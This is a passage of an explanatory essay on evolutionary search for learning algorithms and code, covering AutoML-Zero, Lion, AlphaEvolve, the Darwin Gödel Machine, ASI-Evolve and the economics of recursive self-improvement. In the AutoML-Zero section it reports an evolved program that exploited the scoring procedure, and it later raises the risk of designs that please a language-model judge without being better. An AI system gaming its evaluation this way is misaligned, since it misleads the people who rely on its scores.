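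Even in a full ecosystem of AI systems, intelligence would not have evolved without human design. People would no longer choose the goal, but they would have supplied the starting point, trained models that can already write code. A reader of Boudry's essay made a similar point that dogs that escape and breed on their own are feral rather than wild, and keep many of the traits that people bred into them. Selection also would not necessarily make the systems more intelligent. It would favour whatever left the most copies, which in Tierra was at first a shorter program.

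## AutoML-Zero, which evolved learning algorithms from basic mathematics

Unlike Avida's organisms, which computed fixed logic functions, the programs in AutoML-Zero, the Google system behind the 2020 headline, had to learn from examples. Most earlier work on automated machine learning (AutoML) had searched for new arrangements of parts that experts had designed, such as the layers of a neural network. Real and colleagues note that these search spaces contain so many good solutions that advanced search methods often do only slightly better than random search. In those cases, most of the credit belongs to the people who designed the space. AutoML-Zero had to build whole learning algorithms from basic mathematics, a search space in which good solutions are extremely rare.

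### How the system works

Each candidate is a program with three functions. Setup runs once and stores starting values in a small memory that holds numbers, vectors and matrices. Predict receives the features of one example, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and writes down a prediction. Learn then receives the correct label and can change what is in memory. The system scores a program like this:

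1. Clear the memory and run Setup.
2. For each training example, run Predict and then Learn.
3. For each example in a separate validation set, run only Predict and compare the prediction with the label.
4. Do this for several tasks and use the median accuracy as the score.

The researchers chose 65 operations by imagining a school curriculum that stops just before calculus. The list includes arithmetic, trigonometry, vectors, matrices and random numbers, but leaves out derivatives and every concept specific to machine learning. Most modern learning algorithms use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical weights in the direction that reduces its error. A program in AutoML-Zero could use gradient descent only if it computed that direction from simpler operations.

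AutoML-Zero uses the same evolutionary cycle as the eight-bit example at the start. In the main experiments, each process kept a population of 100 programs, all empty at first, and chose each parent from ten programs drawn from it. A mutation could insert or delete one instruction, replace all the instructions in one of the three functions with random ones, or change one argument of an instruction, such as a constant or a memory address.

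To test enough programs, the researchers had to use very little computation on each one. They compressed each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. They also ran each new program on 20 examples and compared its predictions with those of earlier programs, so that the system could reuse the score of any that behaved identically. This made the search four times as fast, and stopping the evaluation of weak programs early made it another five times as fast. The main experiments used 10,000 processes, which exchanged programs from time to time. In a prize entry, Real and colleagues wrote that a single experiment had evaluated a trillion algorithms.

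### Evolution against random search

Wolpert and Macready had suggested comparing a search method with random search to test whether it suits its problem, and the first AutoML-Zero experiments made that comparison. The easiest tasks were linear regression, where each label is a weighted sum of eight features. Real and colleagues counted a program as acceptable if its error was lower than that of a standard linear model trained by gradient descent. Random search found about one acceptable program in 10⁷. Evolution found five times as many for the same number of evaluations.

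Evolution was still unreliable. Each run tested 10,000 programs, so these rates imply that only about one run in 200 succeeded. A run that produced several acceptable programs counted as only one success.

Evolution's lead over random search grew as the tasks became harder. Real and colleagues reported in their blog post that evolution could be tens of thousands of times faster in a space where as few as one in 10¹² algorithms might be accurate. Random search found no solution when the labels came from a nonlinear rule.

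These results are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. The objective function here scores each program on how well it learns, and the theorem predicts a tie between evolution and random search only if every shuffling of those scores among the programs is equally likely. Evolution won because the scores of similar programs were related, a pattern that shuffling would destroy. For example, a program that has the four instructions a linear model needs in order to learn, but whose learning rate (the size of each adjustment) is too low, still predicts better than a program that learns nothing, and changing one constant can improve it further.

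The experiments therefore answer Bartlett's objection as it applies to the search, since a search doesn't have to be good on every problem to beat chance on problems like these. His doubt about larger and broader problems is harder to test this way. The comparison covered only four kinds of regression task, and people had made all of them easier by allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and fixing the length of each function to match that solution. Without these restrictions, random search would have found nothing even on the linear tasks.

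### A rediscovered neural network

For the nonlinear tasks, the researchers labeled the examples with a "teacher", a small neural network with random weights, to see whether evolution could recover the teacher's code. According to the paper's supplement, this search started from random programs of fixed length, although the introduction mentions empty programs.

With a single teacher, evolution produced a program that contained the teacher's weights as constants, which worked because the weights were the same every time. With up to 100 teachers, each with different weights, no set of constants could score well on all of them. The best program instead started with small random weights and adjusted them to fit each teacher's examples. By choosing many tasks, the researchers had made learning the only way to get a high score, though they had not told the search to produce a learner.

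The evolved program computes its prediction in two layers. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the features and replaces a negative result with zero. The second layer takes a weighted sum of the units' values. If the prediction is wrong, Learn uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the output error to find how each earlier weight should change.

A made-up example with two features and two units shows the steps. The features are 1 and 2, and the label is 2.

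1. Unit one has weights 1 and 1, so its value is 3. Unit two has weights 1 and −1, which gives −1, so its value is 0.
2. The second-layer weights are 0.5 and 2. The prediction is 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 1.5, and the error is 0.5.
3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the scaled error is 0.05. The program adds this to the second-layer weight of every active unit, so unit one's goes from 0.5 to 0.55.
4. It multiplies 0.05 by unit one's old second-layer weight and by each feature. Unit one's own weights rise to 1.025 and 1.05. Unit two was inactive, so its weights stay the same.
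5. On the same example, the program would now predict 0.55 × 3.125, or about 1.72, which is closer to 2.

Step 3 only approximates gradient descent. The exact method would also multiply the change by the unit's value, 3, and so add 0.15. The evolved program skips that multiplication but still learns.

This is less impressive than it first appears, because people had limited the search to the 14 operations that occur in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, and evolution had to put them in a working order.

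### The main experiments

The main experiments removed most of these restrictions. Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations, their lengths could vary, and the programs started empty. The tasks came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and from a collection of handwritten digits. In each task, a program had to learn to tell two classes apart. Ten classes make 45 pairs, and the researchers used 36 for the search and the other nine to choose among the results.

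Real and colleagues report that the first useful programs were linear models with fixed weights. Mutations of these models later produced a flawed version of gradient descent, and further mutations soon fixed the flaws.

In 13 of the 20 experiments Real and colleagues ran, the best program did better on the unseen pairs of classes than a hand-designed two-layer network. They then tuned the constants of the best program from all the experiments and tested it on full-size pictures. They gave the two hand-designed competitors as much computation for tuning as they had used to evolve and tune the winner. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two-class tasks, where guessing would get about 50%.

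| Pictures | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06 | 82.22 | 77.65 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.12 | 85.14 | 59.58 |
| Reduced ImageNet photographs | 80.78 | 78.44 | 76.44 |
| Fashion items | 98.60 | 98.21 | 97.90 |

The search had used none of the pictures in the last three rows, so the program's advantage was not limited to its training data. But its competitors were simple. The best image classifiers of the time relied on techniques that the search space could not express, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across a picture, and batch normalization, which rescales values across a group of examples.

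To see what made the winning program work, the researchers removed parts of it and tuned it again. Accuracy fell by 4.11 percentage points when the program no longer combined weights from different stages of training, by 1.46 when it no longer multiplied features by each other, and by 1.20 when it no longer standardized the size of each adjustment. It fell by only 0.16 when the program no longer added random noise to the pictures.

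At the end of Predict, the program replaced the current weights with the sum of all earlier versions, and at the start of Learn it restored the current ones. These two steps cancelled out during training, but the system never ran Learn during validation, so the summed weights stayed in place and gave better predictions. Nobody had planned for a program to use the scoring procedure this way.

In another set of experiments, the researchers started from the rediscovered network and changed the tasks. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way of adding noise that helps prevent memorization, compared with none of 30 runs with 800 examples. When training was short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when it was long. With ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs calculated the learning rate from the average of the weights, which none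 of the two-class runs did. Real and colleagues did not know why this helped.

That last case is some evidence against Holloway's claim that humans are the only known source of fundamental insights, since the search found something useful that its designers couldn't explain. Gradient descent is a stronger counterexample, if it counts as a fundamental insight, because in the main experiments the search found it without being given derivatives. Holloway could reply that people had discovered gradient descent first and chose a setting where they knew it would work. The prize entry lists six techniques that the system found, including linear regression and gradient descent, and all six were already known.

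The system is also a borderline case for Yampolskiy's finding that nobody had evolved nontrivial software from scratch. After automatic cleaning, the winning program has fewer than twenty instructions. His threshold for nontrivial software was an hour of programming, and an experienced programmer who knew what to write could probably type this program in well under that, though inventing it would take much longer.

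### What people supplied

People contributed to all four design inputs, and they also had work to do once the search was over.

| Where design entered | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Representation | The division into Setup, Predict and Learn, the list of operations, maximum lengths for the functions, and the rule that programs see one example at a time |
| Variation | Three kinds of mutation |
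| Scoring | Labelled pictures, accuracy as the measure, and a limit on running time |
| Starting point | Empty programs in the main experiments, random programs or a working network in the others |
| After the search | Tuning, simplification and repair of the evolved code |

The division into three functions already builds in the idea that a learner predicts, receives the right answer and then adjusts itself. Real and colleagues acknowledge that their search space still has an implicit bias. The programs have no loops, for instance, so evolution has to discover each layer of a deep network separately. A program also processes one example at a time, so it cannot express batch normalization.

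The repairs were necessary because some evolved programs relied on coincidences. A program might use the length of some vector as its learning rate only because that length happened to work well on the compressed pictures. If the vector holds one standardized number per feature, its length is about 4 with 16 features and about 55 with 3,072, so learning can break down on full-size pictures. The researchers looked for such lines by hand and replaced them with tunable constants, a process they described as time-consuming.

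The design of the search also mattered a great deal. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 processes, none of 30 runs of the basic method produced a program better than a plain neural network. With four improvements devised by people (program exchange, the reuse of scores, added digit tasks and early stopping), 53% of runs did. Computing power mattered too, since the improved method failed in all 100 runs with ten processes.

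Of the three claims in "evolving by itself", AutoML-Zero comes closest to meeting the claim that no human designs the solution. No one wrote the winning program or its intermediate versions, although people repaired and tuned some of the results. People designed the search, with fewer constraints than in earlier AutoML projects, and chose its goal, so "without human input" is accurate only for the days when the search was running. The paper's phrase "minimal human design" is fair for the main experiments but not for the rediscovered network, because people had limited that search to the operations used in the answer.

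### Later searches for learning algorithms

Two of AutoML-Zero's four authors, Esteban Real and Quoc Le, helped apply the method to reinforcement learning. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) evolved the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Unlike in AutoML-Zero, people supplied gradient descent and neural networks as building blocks. A search needed only about 20,000 programs, far fewer than AutoML-Zero's trillion.

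Starting from random programs and using two simple control tasks, evolution rediscovered a standard loss called the temporal-difference loss:

δ² = (Q(s, a) − (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)))²

Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward for taking action a in situation s, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and γ gives later rewards less weight. When evolution used only one of the two tasks, it found a version without γ. As with AutoML-Zero's teachers, task variety affected how general the result was.

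The two most successful rules came from searches that started from DQN, an algorithm from 2013 that uses this loss. One of them, DQNReg, is δ² + 0.1 · Q(s, a). The added term discourages high estimates, which helps because DQN tends to overestimate rewards. DQNReg had evolved on small grid worlds, but it also beat DQN on all four Atari video games that Co-Reyes and colleagues reported. Starting from DQN instead of random programs raised the final training score by 40%.

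The Lion optimizer came from evolution that also started with a human design. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in a network's weights. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, filled the first population with copies of AdamW, the usual choice for training large networks, and supplied the gradient as an input. Lion keeps a running average m of past gradients. For each new gradient g, it calculates

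update = sign(0.9 m + 0.1 g), then m ← 0.99 m + 0.01 g

Every weight moves by the same amount and only the direction varies, apart from a separate term that shrinks large weights. The evolved code was messier: it divided a number by the square root of its square, which always gives 1 or −1. People recognized this as the sign function. They also deleted steps that made no difference, including an arcsine.

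Chen and colleagues tested more than two million random programs on a small task, and the best was still much worse than AdamW. Their evolutionary search beat both random search and a version of AdamW with evolved constants, even though each had four times as much computation. The comparison with random search is less informative than the one in AutoML-Zero, because only the evolutionary search started from AdamW. The comparison with tuned AdamW is fairer and shows that evolution did more than adjust the constants.

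Google has used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. Lion raised the accuracy of one image network from 75.48% to 77.44%, but on some large language and image-text datasets its difference from AdamW was not statistically significant. The search tended to produce optimizers that suited only its small test tasks. Their scores on those tasks kept rising while their performance on larger ones fell, so the researchers added further rounds of selection on larger tasks.

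*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) calls this kind of search inefficient, noting that the search for Lion needed 30,000 evaluations per run even with its head start. Finkelstein and Brum (2026) also drew on human designs in a smaller project, *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*. They gave the search the quantities that existing optimizers use, but did not put the optimizers themselves into the population. For 25 of 30 combinations of a small network and a formula to learn, evolution found a rule that beat the best tuned standard optimizer. Each combination had its own search, training lasted only ten passes through the data, and the winning rules had no common form. The rules are specialized, and the results give little reason to expect one that does well everywhere.

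Researchers used gradients rather than evolution to develop DiscoRL, a reinforcement-learning rule published in *Nature* in 2025. On their project page, *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe the rule as a neural network that determines how agents update themselves. It started with random weights, not a human design. Many agents, each in its own environment, used it to learn. The researchers then calculated a gradient that showed how to change the rule to improve the agents' performance, and repeated the process.

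The gradient gives a direction for improvement as well as a score, so this is not black-box search and the no-free-lunch theorem for search doesn't cover it. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL outperformed many existing algorithms and worked in environments they had not used to discover it. Adding more varied environments made the rule stronger. People still chose those environments, designed the network that represents the rule, and decided that agents would learn from rewards by reducing a loss.

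DiscoRL is good evidence that a search can produce a strong learning rule without starting from one. The evidence for evolution alone is more limited, because its most useful results here, DQNReg and Lion, both started from successful human algorithms. Evolution may not have needed those algorithms, since Chen and colleagues started from AdamW to save time and did not report an evolutionary search for optimizers that started from nothing.

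*OPTScientist* (2026) describes a trade-off that all these projects face. A search through unrestricted code produces many invalid programs, while a narrow space tends to yield only variations on known methods. Some researchers now have language models propose the changes instead of making them at random. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) prohibited several standard mechanisms, including temporal-difference errors, to see whether new rules would emerge.

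## Evolution guided by language models

AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random, and most random changes do not improve a program. Many later projects have a large language model write the changes. Such a model is a neural network trained to predict the text in a huge collection, which was written mostly by people and includes a lot of computer code. Given a program and a request to improve it, the model writes the kind of edit a programmer might try. Joel Lehman, one of the inventors of novelty search, worked on an early system of this kind, Evolution through Large Models. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes its language models as "intelligent mutation operators".

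### A bias learned from human text

A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a program needs one particular line of 30 characters. There are 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, so random typing would produce the line about once in 10⁵⁹ attempts. Now suppose that a language model gives each correct character a probability of 0.8 as it writes. It will produce the whole line about once in 800 attempts. By Dembski and Marks's measure, the model contributes about 187 bits of active information. (AutoML-Zero did far better than random typing too, because it inserted whole instructions instead of single characters.)

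In no-free-lunch terms, the model gives the search a strong bias towards programs like those people write. By the inner-product formula, this helps if such programs tend to score well on the problems the search faces. They often do, because people write programs to solve problems and also choose the problems for these searches. Shuffling the scores among all possible programs would remove the advantage. The bias could even hinder the search if the best program looked unlike anything people write.

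The no-free-lunch theorem for search doesn't strictly cover these systems because, like Levin's search, they aren't black-box searches. The language model usually takes a description of the problem as input.

Holloway's view that people must supply the insight has more support here than it had with AutoML-Zero, because much of the bias comes from text that people wrote. But those writers did not have these particular problems in mind, and nobody has to select the relevant knowledge by hand. A language model can also propose mutations to fix particular weaknesses, which is part of the job Turing gave his human experimenter.

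### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was an early success for this approach. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it to evolve short functions that construct mathematical objects. Two years later, the company introduced a more powerful successor, AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues compare the two systems in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

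| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10 to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language |
| Proposals needed from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a larger language model | No benefit | Better results |
| Time to score one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Up to hours on many processors |
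| What the model reads | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, instructions, background material and test results |

AlphaEvolve repeats the following cycle:

1. A person has supplied a starting program, marked the parts that may change, and written an evaluator, which runs a program and returns one or more scores.
2. The system draws a parent program from a database, along with some other earlier programs for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
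3. A language model writes an edit by naming a piece of code to remove and the code to put in its place. The original version used two models, a fast one (Gemini 2.0 Flash) for most proposals and a stronger one (Gemini 2.0 Pro) for occasional better ones.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the evaluator, usually with quick tests first so that it wastes little time on broken programs.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores. The database is designed to keep a variety of good programs as well as the best one.

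Language models often make mistakes, but the evaluator filters out wrong suggestions if it gives them low scores, so they only use up some computing time. The method therefore works only when a computer can grade the answers. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand, and mostly stay within mathematics, computer science and the tuning of computer systems.

The starting program has to run, but it can be as simple as a function that always returns the same number. People have also given AlphaEvolve a working method to improve. The language model is, in a sense, also part of the starting point, because it brings knowledge that the program lacks.

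### A new way to multiply matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The usual method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of smaller matrices, and using his method on the grid and again on the smaller matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part.

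Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can be divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, each block into another 4 × 4 grid, and so on for five levels. Multiplying two such matrices takes 48⁵ multiplications with the new method, about 10% fewer than the 49⁵ needed with the old one.

Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), called this an improvement on the best method previously known in this setting. Novikov and colleagues add in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but that they can't be applied recursively. Researchers had also found a method with 47 multiplications for arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. Multiplying two complex numbers takes several multiplications of real numbers, so the new method isn't automatically faster for matrices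 of real numbers. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets the next challenge of finding a method that uses 47 or fewer multiplications and allows complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that looks for multiplication methods by gradient descent, rather than evolving the methods themselves. People supplied a standard version of that program to start from. The evaluator ran each new version from several random starting points and recorded the lowest number of multiplications it achieved and how often it did so. This rewarded partial progress, since a program that reached 49 more reliably than its parent scored higher even if it never reached 48.

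The successful version took 15 mutations. The language model had changed how the program chose its initial numbers, added random noise to help it explore, and added a penalty for numbers far from a whole or half number. The penalty shows how human guidance can enter through the prompt. Exact methods usually consist of simple numbers, so the researchers had asked the model, in plain English, for solutions close to whole numbers, and the model worked out how to put this into code.

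The same approach improved the best known results for 14 matrix sizes. For example, it reduced the multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 6 matrix from 93 to 90. It only matched the existing records of 23 for two 3 × 3 matrices and 93 for two 5 × 5 matrices. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

### Open problems and Google's computers

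Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. In one problem, the goal is to arrange as many equal spheres as possible so that they all touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Some gains were tiny, such as lowering one bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

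Even the tiny gains are evidence that the search did more than retrieve answers from the training text, since no published answer was as good. But the mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems where it made progress, and advised on how to state them. They picked problems that suited the method, so the 20% is a poor guide to how it would do on a random sample of open problems.

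Google has put some of these results to use. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula that helps to decide which machine should run each job in the company's data centres. It started from the formula already in use and evaluated new versions in a simulator of the data centres. The new formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Google's family of language models. This made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

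AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so a language model helped make its successors faster to train, though the effect was small. If a 23% speed-up means that the operation does 1.23 times as much work in the same time, the operation had taken up only about 5% of training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that. A third improvement removed some unnecessary bits from a chip's circuit design, but tools used later in the design process caught the same problem independently.

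Other groups have since built similar systems, including the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to mathematics again, and notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. In 2026, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* applied the system to a form of encryption that lets computers work on data without decrypting it. People again provided the evaluator, along with expert instructions and an initial code example.

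Google DeepMind reported that most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians and other experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months finding constraints and rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions. They often discovered what they needed to specify only after seeing early results. The two accounts are compatible because a first attempt can be quick while a good formulation takes much longer. But counting only the final run leaves out most of this human work.

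### Testing evolution and the model separately

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time. One version removed evolution by giving the language model the same starting program every time, so that it could not build on earlier successes. Another used only a small language model, and a third left the background information out of the prompt. All three did clearly worse on the matrix problem for the same amount of computing, and the versions without evolution or background information also did worse on the sphere problem. Each result was an average of three runs.

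So both evolution and the model's bias contributed. Even a language model with extensive relevant knowledge did better when it could improve its own earlier attempts. Evolution also did better with a stronger model, as one would expect if the model's knowledge of programming was guiding the changes.

These experiments did not include a version with random mutations, so they don't show how well AlphaEvolve would have done without any language model. Random mutation would probably do very badly on hundreds of lines of ordinary code, where most small changes break the program. AutoML-Zero avoided that problem by using short programs in a special language, but it needed a trillion candidates. FunSearch needed millions and AlphaEvolve thousands. The three systems worked on different problems, so these counts are only a rough guide to what the language model contributes.

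### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

AlphaEvolve improves other programs, while its own evolutionary algorithm and language models normally stay the same. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that evolves also makes the changes. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested each change on coding problems instead.

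The system starts with a simple coding agent, which is a language model connected to tools for working with code. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
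3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add that feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks agents to fix problems in real software, and Polyglot asks them to write programs in several languages. On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0% of the problems and the best evolved agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One improvement let agents view particular lines of a file and replace particular pieces of text, whereas the first agent could only view or replace the whole file. Another had agents make several attempts at a problem and use a language model to choose the best.

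These scores are dated because they come from language models released in 2024 and early 2025. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, since picking the best of many agents on a small test favours those that were lucky or happened to suit that test. The score rose by 24 percentage points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot problems that guided the search, but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench scores also come from a subset of the benchmark that the search used to compare agents.

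Two further experiments each removed one feature of the system. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never edited their successors. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, which supports the claim that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving agents. In the second, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest working version, so a bad change made all later progress harder. With the archive, the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included two agents that scored worse than their parents. In Avida, the lineage that evolved the equality function also went through a large drop in fitness.

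The evolved agents kept some of their advantage when Zhang and colleagues changed the language model or the benchmark. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with o3-mini as the language model | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, using the agent that evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
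| SWE-bench, using the agent that evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

So the search had found more widely useful tools and working methods, though the gain in the last row is small. The choice of language model also mattered a lot. With the same evolved code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost twice as many problems as o3-mini.

Evolution improved the code around the language model, but the model itself never changed during the search. On SWE-bench, every agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which a company had already trained at great expense. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive also stayed fixed, and people had chosen the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits what their system can achieve. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the resulting agent still fell short of the best closed-source agents, which teams of experts had designed.

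### Changing the model or the improvement procedure

Later projects have tried to relax these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on clades, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent that scores poorly can still be valuable if it tends to have successful descendants. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem.

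Other systems make the improvement procedure itself editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* cites Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as examples and reports that they improved performance in more than one field. AlphaEvolve does this to a limited extent, since it can evolve the instructions in its prompts alongside the programs. Removing this feature worsened its results on the matrix problem.

A few projects also change the language model. Novikov and colleagues cite work by Surina and others that keeps training the model by reinforcement learning during the search, so that it learns from the programs that did well. They say it is not yet known whether this would help at AlphaEvolve's scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their machine could also rewrite the code that trains its language model, but they left this for future work because the training takes so much computing.

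The no-free-lunch theorem applies even to a black-box search that rewrites itself, because the search is still a rule for choosing the next candidate based on earlier scores. Self-rewriting does not improve the search's average performance over all possible problems. It helps only if changes that worked on earlier problems tend to work on later ones, as in Wolpert's example of professors Smith and Jones. Dembski and Marks's argument about the search for a search is no obstacle either, because these systems modify a procedure that already works instead of drawing one at random.

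### Evolving the parts of AI systems

Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, applied the method to AI research. Their system designs parts of language models, ways of cleaning training data, and learning algorithms. Testing one design for a language model can take hours of training on expensive chips, so the system can try far fewer candidates than FunSearch could, and Xu and colleagues conclude that it cannot choose them blindly.

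They therefore gave it a "cognition base", a collection of notes on existing research. For the language-model designs, this held about 150 entries from 100 papers. In each round, the system retrieves notes that seem relevant and gives them to a language model, which writes a new design. The system then tests the design, and a second component analyses the results and stores its conclusions for later rounds. Human knowledge enters this search through both the language model's training and the notes.

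The designs were for linear attention, which lets a language model process text with computation that grows in proportion to the text's length. In the standard method, doubling the length quadruples the computation. The search started from DeltaNet, a human design, and over 1,773 rounds found 105 designs that beat it in medium-sized tests. Xu and colleagues then trained five of them at a larger scale. They report that the best gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times the 0.34 points gained by Mamba2, a recent human design.

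| Design | Eight benchmarks used in the search | Six other benchmarks | All fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 (human) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best evolved design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

The comparison is biased toward the evolved design, because eight of the fourteen benchmarks had guided the search. On the other six, it beat DeltaNet by only 0.25 points and Mamba2 by slightly more. It was also the best of five evolved designs, and another of the five gained only 0.07 points overall. The results are good evidence that the search can produce designs competitive with recent human ones, but weak evidence that it does three times as well as human researchers.

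Xu and colleagues also attribute 51.7% of all the designs to ideas from the notes on papers and 38.2% to the system's earlier experiments, and classify 10.1% as novel. Among the 105 successful designs, the novel share was 6.6%, while the share from earlier experiments rose to 44.8%. So, like many human researchers, the system mostly refined and combined existing ideas and used its own results to identify which of them worked.

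They tested whether the notes were necessary by running the system without them on a simpler problem, fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The search started more slowly and could stay at low scores for a long time, but it eventually improved. When they removed the analysis of results instead, the search started well and then hit a long plateau. In a separate test, choosing parents at random worked well early on but fell behind methods that took scores or variety into account, so selection still mattered even with the knowledge in the language model and the notes. Even without the notes, the system still had human knowledge from the language model.

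The gains for learning algorithms look larger. Xu and colleagues compared evolved algorithms with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method for training language models. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the score rose from 20.00% with GRPO to 31.67% with an evolved algorithm, a gain of three or four questions out of 30. As with the language-model designs, people chose the starting algorithm and supplied notes, this time from ten papers.

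In both projects, another language model provided part of the score by judging qualities such as a design's originality or complexity. This lets a search reward qualities that are hard to measure, which would be useful for something as broad as general intelligence. But it also makes Goodhart's law a greater concern, since the search could end up producing designs that score well with the judge without being better. Xu and colleagues used actual training runs for the final comparison.

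### Whether the improvements feed on themselves

Some organizations now explicitly pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation makes the next improvement easier. Sakana AI, whose researchers helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, has a lab devoted to it. The company Recursive launched in May 2026 without publishing any technical results. Zhang and colleagues call their work a step toward "self-accelerating" AI, and Xu and colleagues call theirs evidence that a closed loop of AI research is feasible.

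A loop can exist without producing acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their main calculation, it depends on three quantities multiplied together:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to better algorithms > 1

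Each quantity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to the research effort, and more research produces still better algorithms. If the product of these quantities is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the process dies out. If it is above 1, progress keeps speeding up, at least until something else limits it.

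Cunningham and colleagues estimated the product using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, as their measure of capabilities. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough".

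These figures put the product at about 0.6. An initial 10% improvement in algorithms would then lead to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, levelling off at a total of roughly 25%. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also see ample evidence that the return has been increasing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

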